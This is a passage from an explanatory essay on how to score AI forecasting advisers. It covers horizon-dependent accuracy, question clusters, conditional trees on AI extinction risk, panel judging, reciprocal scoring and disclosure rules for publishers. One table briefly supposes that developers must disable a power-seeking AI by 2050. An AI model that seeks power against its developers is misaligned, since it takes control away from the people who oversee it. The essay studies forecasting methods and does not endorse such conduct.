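The institute's July report doesn't break down ForecastBench scores by horizon, but results from the game Freeciv give some idea of how rankings might change with it. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' scores on yes-or-no questions about the game with their scores on ForecastBench's data questions. The correlation was 0.63 for game questions 30 turns ahead. It was 0.17 at 150 turns, which could easily be chance, and 0.48 at 210 turns. A model's score on real-world questions was therefore a decent guide to how well it would forecast the game 30 turns ahead, but a less dependable one at longer horizons.

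Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for ranges instead of a yes or no. Each model gave five values for a future quantity, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast. The researchers scored the whole range with a measure that in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. More capable models did better at 30 turns, where the correlation between general ability and accuracy was 0.67, but worse at 210 turns, where it was −0.42.

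Stronger models were better at detecting accelerating growth, and they raised the top of their forecast range to match. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, their forecasts were therefore much further off than those of weaker models, which had detected less of the acceleration. Stronger models also did worse than weaker ones on simulated epidemics, but not on series that grew in a straight line before crashing.

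The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. The researchers picked those cases because the trend broke, which makes a reversal easier to find. They did not pick the measles data for that reason. Across 1,339 seasons of measles cases in American states before there was a vaccine, more capable models did better than less capable ones two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead.

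None of this showed up on yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv games, where more capable models still did better at the longest horizon. Two forecasters might both give a 70% chance that cases will exceed 1,000, and so get the same Brier score, even if one's range goes up to 5,000 and the other's goes up to five million. This is Taleb's distinction between a binary and an exposure, and here the models' ranking reverses depending on which is scored. A client who picked the AI with the best yes-or-no record could get the one that is worst at judging how large an epidemic or a price bubble will become.

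The tests made forecasting harder for the models in some ways. Most gave them numbers without saying what the numbers measured, and the researchers limited how much the models could reason about the real data. The stronger models did better again when told that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country, but naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were roughly seven million times too high. A specialized system that looks up past inflations might avoid such errors, but its score on yes-or-no questions wouldn't show whether it did.

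These horizons are still short compared with the decades that some strategies cover. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment for those, in which an AI with no knowledge of modern events tries to forecast them. Developers would have to train the AI only on text written before 1997, because a current model told to pretend that it is 1997 can't set aside what it knows. The AI could then answer the questions about nuclear weapons and borders that Tetlock put to experts that year, and researchers could immediately score its forecasts at 5, 10 and 25 years and compare them with the experts' forecasts. Hindsight would not bias the questions, since Tetlock wrote them before anyone knew the answers.

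No long-range scores from such a model seem to have been published. Far less digital text survives from before 1997 than from after it, so the model would probably be weaker than the advisers people can now buy, and a poor score might reflect only that weakness. Misdated pages and modern introductions to old books can also add later knowledge to the training text. There is also only one history to test the forecasts against. Training more models on text up to 1950 or 1975 would provide more periods to forecast, but the earlier the cutoff, the less text there is to learn from.

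## Attempts to score large questions indirectly

Training an AI only on old text would let researchers score it on long-range questions that have since resolved. It wouldn't help with questions that never resolve, such as whether the chip controls did more good than harm. For those, researchers have proposed scoring the AI against a substitute, such as the outcomes of smaller related events, a panel's later verdict, or other skilled people's forecasts. The AI's score then depends partly on how good the substitute is.

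### Question clusters

Tetlock's main example in 2015 was whether China would become more aggressive. No source can settle that, but tournament organizers can ask about several events that would be more likely if it did. His list included a clash with Japan near disputed islands, a move against the Philippines at the Second Thomas Shoal, an attempt to stop US naval forces in part of the western Pacific, drone sales, and defense spending. He called such a set of questions a question cluster.

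Experts first estimate how likely each event is if China is becoming more aggressive, and how likely it is otherwise. Dividing one figure by the other gives a likelihood ratio. When the question resolves, an official multiplies the odds on the large question by that ratio. Suppose the official starts at 30%, which means odds of 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). With invented ratios, three results would change the estimate like this:

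| Result | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese ships clash | 2 | 46% |
| Chinese and Philippine ships clash | 1.5 | 56% |
| Defense spending grows less than expected | 0.8 | 51% |

The calculation assumes that each result adds new information. If the same order from Beijing caused both clashes, the second mostly repeats the first. Its ratio might then be only 1.1, and the final estimate would be 43%. The eight-point difference comes entirely from a judgment about how the clashes are related.

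A cluster of questions can be useful before any of them resolves. Suppose the experts give a clash with Japan a 40% chance if China is becoming more aggressive and a 20% chance if it isn't. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive should put the chance of a clash at 26%. If an AI with an excellent record puts it at 50%, the official should raise the estimate of Chinese aggression from 30% to about 35%. This is the most direct way for a record on small questions to inform a large one. But the record is evidence only for the AI's 50%. The experts supplied the 40% and the 20%, and nobody can score those estimates without a settled list of the years in which China was becoming more aggressive.

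The political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a clash could be a brief response to one provocation, and that several clashes needn't mean China would act more aggressively on something big. Tetlock agreed, but replied that the events in a cluster are somewhat distinct, so together they shift the debate toward one side. He also thought that taking part in a tournament makes even very opinionated people a little more careful. His reply supports using clusters as evidence. Levi's objection still limits what a track record can show, because an adviser could predict every clash correctly and be wrong about what the clashes mean.

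In 2015, Tetlock said that nobody had yet built clusters on a large scale. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say that each event should be strongly related to the large outcome and only weakly related to the other events, which reduces the repetition problem. They acknowledge that there is no objective way to check whether the experts who choose the events are doing a good job.

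### Conditional trees

Conditional trees are a more systematic way to find small questions that matter. McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as reducing the population to below 5,000. It works as follows:

1. In an interview of about an hour, an expert gives a probability for the large question.
2. The expert names earlier events that seem at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The interviewers began by asking about 2030, 2050 and 2070, and later let experts choose other years.
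3. For each event, the expert gives a new probability for the large question, assuming that the event happens.
4. Question writers turn the events into resolvable questions.
5. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and what they would believe afterward, and the researchers use the answers to rank the questions by expected information.

The ranking favors questions whose answers are likely to change a forecaster's mind. It uses the same kind of formula that *CruxBench* applies to market prices, averaged over the possible answers. Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster a 10% chance, and a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. Seeing the sign would raise the forecaster's estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. Learning whether the sign appears would remove about 14% of the forecaster's uncertainty, on average. If a different sign would raise the estimate to 90%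 but had only a 0.1% chance of appearing, learning whether it appears would remove about 0.5%.

The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters helped narrow down by spending about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues then had superforecasters compare 13 of the questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. About 20% of the interview questions concerned concrete harms from AI, compared with 7% of a larger set of questions from the sites. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary question writing leaves out what experts care about.

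However, the superforecasters all put the risk of extinction below 1%. A separate group of 11 experts, nearly all of whom put it at 5% or more, valued different questions. For some of the questions, the table shows how much of its uncertainty each group expected the answer to remove.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, traveling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
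| By 2030, extinction-level pathogens are feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI passes tests of both general ability and alignment (doing what people intend) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (a popular Metaculus question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The experts ranked the Metaculus question third of the 13 they considered, so the ninefold advantage might not hold for them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between people who were worried about AI and people who were skeptical. The two sides would learn the most from largely different questions, so settling one side's doubts often wouldn't persuade the other.

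These scores are also small. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffective response, would remove only 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. One enthusiastic answer can strongly affect an average of eight people's answers, and McCaslin and colleagues say this happened with the question about voting and travel. For every question, at least one respondent would learn little or nothing from the result.

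The ranking measures what forecasters say would change their minds, and they may be wrong about what would or what should. Many of them struggled at first to give consistent conditional forecasts, which has also been difficult for AI models. Researchers can begin checking in 2030, when the earliest questions resolve, by asking the same forecasters whether their estimates changed as they had predicted. That would test how well the forecasters predicted their own changes of mind, but it wouldn't show whether their estimates had become more accurate.

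In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues proposed ranking questions by an evidence ratio. It divides the gap between the average forecasts of the larger question after a yes and after a no on the smaller one by how much forecasters disagree within each case. If forecasters average 20% after a yes and 5% after a no, and their answers typically vary by 5 points in both cases, the ratio is 3. A question about who wins the World Series would score close to zero. The ratio favors questions whose answers would bring forecasters into agreement, which is useful in a debate, but a question can also score highly because forecasters all make the same mistake.

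### Letting a panel decide

Drazen Prelec, an MIT researcher who worked with Tetlock's project, suggested putting the large question itself into a tournament by asking forecasters to predict how a panel of experts would answer it. For example, forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts on Russia would conclude at the end of 2016 that the country had become more aggressive than in 2015. The forecasts would be scored against the panel's conclusion, so the question needs no definition of "aggressive".

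An organizer could appoint a similar panel to vote in 2030 on whether the chip controls had been worth their cost. The vote would provide a source for resolving the part of the adviser's sentence that had none. But a forecaster would have to predict who will be on the panel and how they will weigh a year's delay against Nvidia's lost sales. The question would be as vague as before, and the panel would have to interpret it.

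An unreliable panel also makes it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose the panel on Russia would say yes 90% of the time if the country had become more aggressive, and 50% of the time if it hadn't. One forecaster puts the chance that Russia has become more aggressive at 80%, and another puts it at 20%. If both know how the panel behaves, they should forecast a yes vote at 82% and 58%. Their disagreement has shrunk from 60 points to 24, so their scores will differ much less than their views of Russia do. Someone who knows the panelists well but little about Russia could outscore both.

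According to Telling the Future, the AI company Preseen is now forecasting which plan from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* report will most closely resemble what happens, a question that needs a similar judgment. In the report's Plan A, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

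A detailed scenario gives a judge more to compare with reality than the word "aggressive" does. But real events will probably match some details and not others. If a long chip shortage delayed superintelligence until 2040, and the two governments had agreed on nothing, the date would match Plan A but the cause wouldn't, and the judge would have to decide which matters more.

Organizers can reduce these problems by naming the judges in advance, publishing how they should weigh such details, and hiding the forecasts from them until they have voted. Organizers could also let each opposing side choose its own panel. If the panels reached different verdicts, a client would know that the score depended heavily on who was judging.

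### Predicting what other forecasters will say

A panel that votes in 2030 can't help someone choose an adviser now. Reciprocal scoring can produce a score within days, because forecasters predict one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Organizers recruit people with strong records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Forecasters who expect the other team to look hard for the truth therefore have a good reason to do the same.

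Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can go wrong if they expect each other to be lazy. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. Once they agree, none of them can gain by changing their answer. If everyone knows that one of them always works hard, the others' best strategy is to work hard too. Organizers can encourage hard work by choosing people who value their reputations and by having them discuss their reasoning with teammates.

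In June 2021, the researchers tested whether the method produces accurate forecasts. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten things that would be known at the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 vaccinations. One group could win prizes for being closest to the actual outcomes, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes by lottery. The table shows the median error of each group relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, where lower is better.

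| Group | Error in central estimates | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People trying to match superforecasters did about as well as people trying to match reality, and clearly better than those with no reason to be accurate. They did slightly worse on the whole range of their forecasts. This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to make good short-range forecasts, but not whether a high reciprocal score identifies a good forecaster, which matters more for a track record.

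The second experiment, in the summer of 2020, dealt with questions that nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then re-estimated the 2020 deaths under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, such as a mask mandate, and the 2021 deaths under some of them. These were causal forecasts rather than ordinary conditional ones, because the forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same.

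The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order would prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year. Later research by others supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It found less support for stay-at-home orders, though the forecasters had judged a stricter order than most American ones.

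The teams' forecasts of total deaths show that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Someone who predicted 300,000 deaths for 2021 would have been much closer to the truth than someone who predicted the median, but would have earned a smaller bonus. Keeping the teams apart didn't prevent this shared error, probably because they were reading the same news and the same epidemiological models. The mathematical argument for reciprocal scoring assumes that each person's evidence is centered on the truth, so it can't rule out an error that everyone shares.

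Even without a shared error, forecasters may give answers that differ from what they believe. In a survey after the experiment, seven of 19 participants said they sometimes hadn't reported their true beliefs. Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team has missed, although an adviser is most valuable when it has noticed something others haven't.

A developer could already score an AI by comparing its answers to unresolvable questions with the median of a superforecaster panel. The AI that best imitated the panel, including its mistakes, would score highest. In 2022, for example, an AI would have scored best by copying superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress. Replacing the panel with other AIs would be cheaper, but models trained on much of the same text may agree for that reason alone.

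### Who supplies the questions

Another approach keeps ordinary resolution but changes who writes the questions. In 2015, Tetlock imagined a contest between two camps of economists, one favoring government stimulus and the other austerity. Each camp would propose ten or twenty questions that it expected to answer better than its rivals, and both would answer all of them. A camp that did better on both its own questions and its rivals' would win convincingly, and the losers would look foolish if they refused to change their minds.

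In the dispute over chip controls, Huang's side might ask what share of AI chips sold in China in 2028 will be Chinese-made, and Amodei's might ask how much computing power the largest Chinese lab will have. Someone who answered both well would understand more of the dispute than someone who had predicted the number of names on the Entity List. But each side would still tend to choose questions about things it can measure and thinks it knows well. Neither would ask about a danger both had overlooked, and a side could win more through better knowledge of the chip industry than through better judgment about policy.

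It is hard to persuade prominent people to take part. Tetlock pointed out that their admirers already expect them to win, so the most they can do is keep the reputation they have. He repeated this at a conference in June 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026). An AI has no reputation to protect, although the company selling it does. A client could have one AI write questions based on Huang's published arguments and another write questions based on Amodei's, then test several advisers on both sets without either man's cooperation.

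Decision-makers can also supply the questions. At the same conference, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute said researchers should start with what policymakers care about, not with the academic literature. This gives officials more relevant questions if they know what to ask.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a 2026 essay, criticizes forecasters for spending weeks on definitions while senior officials are unsure which risks to look at. The writer is a former British Treasury official who later worked at the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization. People building AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, told the writer that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. The writer thinks a forecast is most useful when it reveals that two people in the same meeting have probabilities 40 percentage points apart, which doesn't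 require either of them to be especially accurate.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* makes the broader criticism that there is little evidence of forecasts leading to better decisions. Such evidence is hard to get because nobody can see what would have happened if an official had decided without the forecast. Still, if the main problem is that officials don't know what to ask, a more accurate adviser won't solve that problem.

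Telling the Future argues that decision-makers need to explore many alternatives, and that asking human forecasters about each one is often too slow and expensive. Cheap AI forecasts help because an official who pays a few dollars for each can afford to ask fifty questions and find that forty were useless. An official could also build an inexpensive version of a conditional tree by asking an AI the same large question repeatedly, each time assuming a different answer to some smaller question, to see which answers change the forecast.

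Scoring a large question through smaller ones would rely on the AI's conditional forecasts and on its choice of smaller questions, which was weak in the *CruxBench* test. Some developers are trying to build importance into the process. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into yes-or-no questions and forecasts. It filters the questions by quality and by priority, which includes importance, tractability, neglectedness and urgency. An official should still check the priorities, because an AI that misjudges what matters could discard the most useful questions before anyone sees them. Favoring urgent questions could also bring back the preference for short horizons.

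### A portfolio of questions

Because every substitute has weaknesses, Karger and colleagues (2022) recommend combining them in a portfolio of rigorous and relevant questions. They call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and scores based on other forecasters' judgments the silver standard. They would trust a silver-standard measure only to the extent that it reduced random variation or bias in people's estimates, or predicted outcomes researchers could check.

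Researchers could test whether people who predict their peers well also predict events well by asking both kinds of question about the same event. A forecaster would give the probability of a disaster by 2040 and also predict another team's median probability. The prediction about the other team could be scored almost immediately, while the probability of the disaster would be scored in 2040. With enough such pairs resolving after one, two and five years, researchers could see how strong the connection is and how quickly it weakens. Karger and colleagues guessed that skill at predicting peers fades more slowly than skill at predicting events as forecasts look further ahead.

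They also proposed a contest that scores explanations, which ordinary tournaments ignore. Each team reads the other's reasons and may change its forecasts. An explanation earns credit for how much it improves the readers' accuracy:

Credit = (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)², averaged over readers

If an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 60%, the credit is 0.36 − 0.16, or 0.20, if the event happens and −0.20 if it doesn't. This rule would suit AI advisers, whose clients often have to decide how far a long report should change their minds. An adviser that wrote persuasive nonsense would lose points, even if its own forecasts were excellent. The rule still works only for events that resolve, so it can't show whether an explanation of the chip controls' overall value was right.

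A portfolio can provide an estimate of the unknown *x* in the invented example of 100 judgments. If substitutes suggested a Brier score of 0.20 on strategic judgments, the importance-weighted error would be 0.174, compared with 0.111 in the record. That would be a better guess than ignoring those judgments, but nobody would know how far 0.20 was from the true score. Combining everything into one score would hide this uncertainty. A client learns more from separate scores for questions settled by events, questions settled by a panel, and questions where the adviser only had to match other forecasters.

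### What a publisher could disclose

A company that publishes an AI's record could describe how it selected the questions without waiting for any of these methods to mature. Here is what such a disclosure might contain for an invented adviser:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | 60% by another company's AI, 30% by clients, 10% by the seller |
| What the filters removed | 5,000 drafts: 3,000 unclear, 1,500 due to resolve too late, 500 with nearly certain answers |
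| Horizons of scored forecasts | 70% under three months, 25% from three months to a year, 5% longer |
| Share of advice scored | 15 of the 50 judgments in a typical report |

A client could see from the authorship figures whether the seller had written most of its own test. Removing unclear drafts is sensible but may remove the most important ones, so the company should publish a random sample of the discarded drafts. Outsiders could then rate the importance of discarded and surviving questions without knowing which were which. Nobody can do this for FutureSearch's questions until the company describes the drafts it discarded.

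Accuracy figures for each range of horizons, along with the number of forecasts still unresolved, would be more useful than a single average. The company should also list the questions that it annulled or that the adviser skipped. It could send each forecast to an independent registry on the day the adviser makes it, so that the company can't quietly drop embarrassing ones.

The share of advice scored is the hardest figure to produce, because someone has to decide what counts as a judgment. "The controls will weaken China's position" might be one judgment or several. An outside reviewer, or an AI from another company, could list the judgments in a random sample of the adviser's reports, using the same published rules for every seller. The client could then mark the ones that would change a decision. Suppose a report contains 50 judgments and the adviser's record includes 15 of them, or 30%.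 If the client marked ten of the 50 and the record included only one of those ten, it would cover 10% of the judgments that would change a decision.
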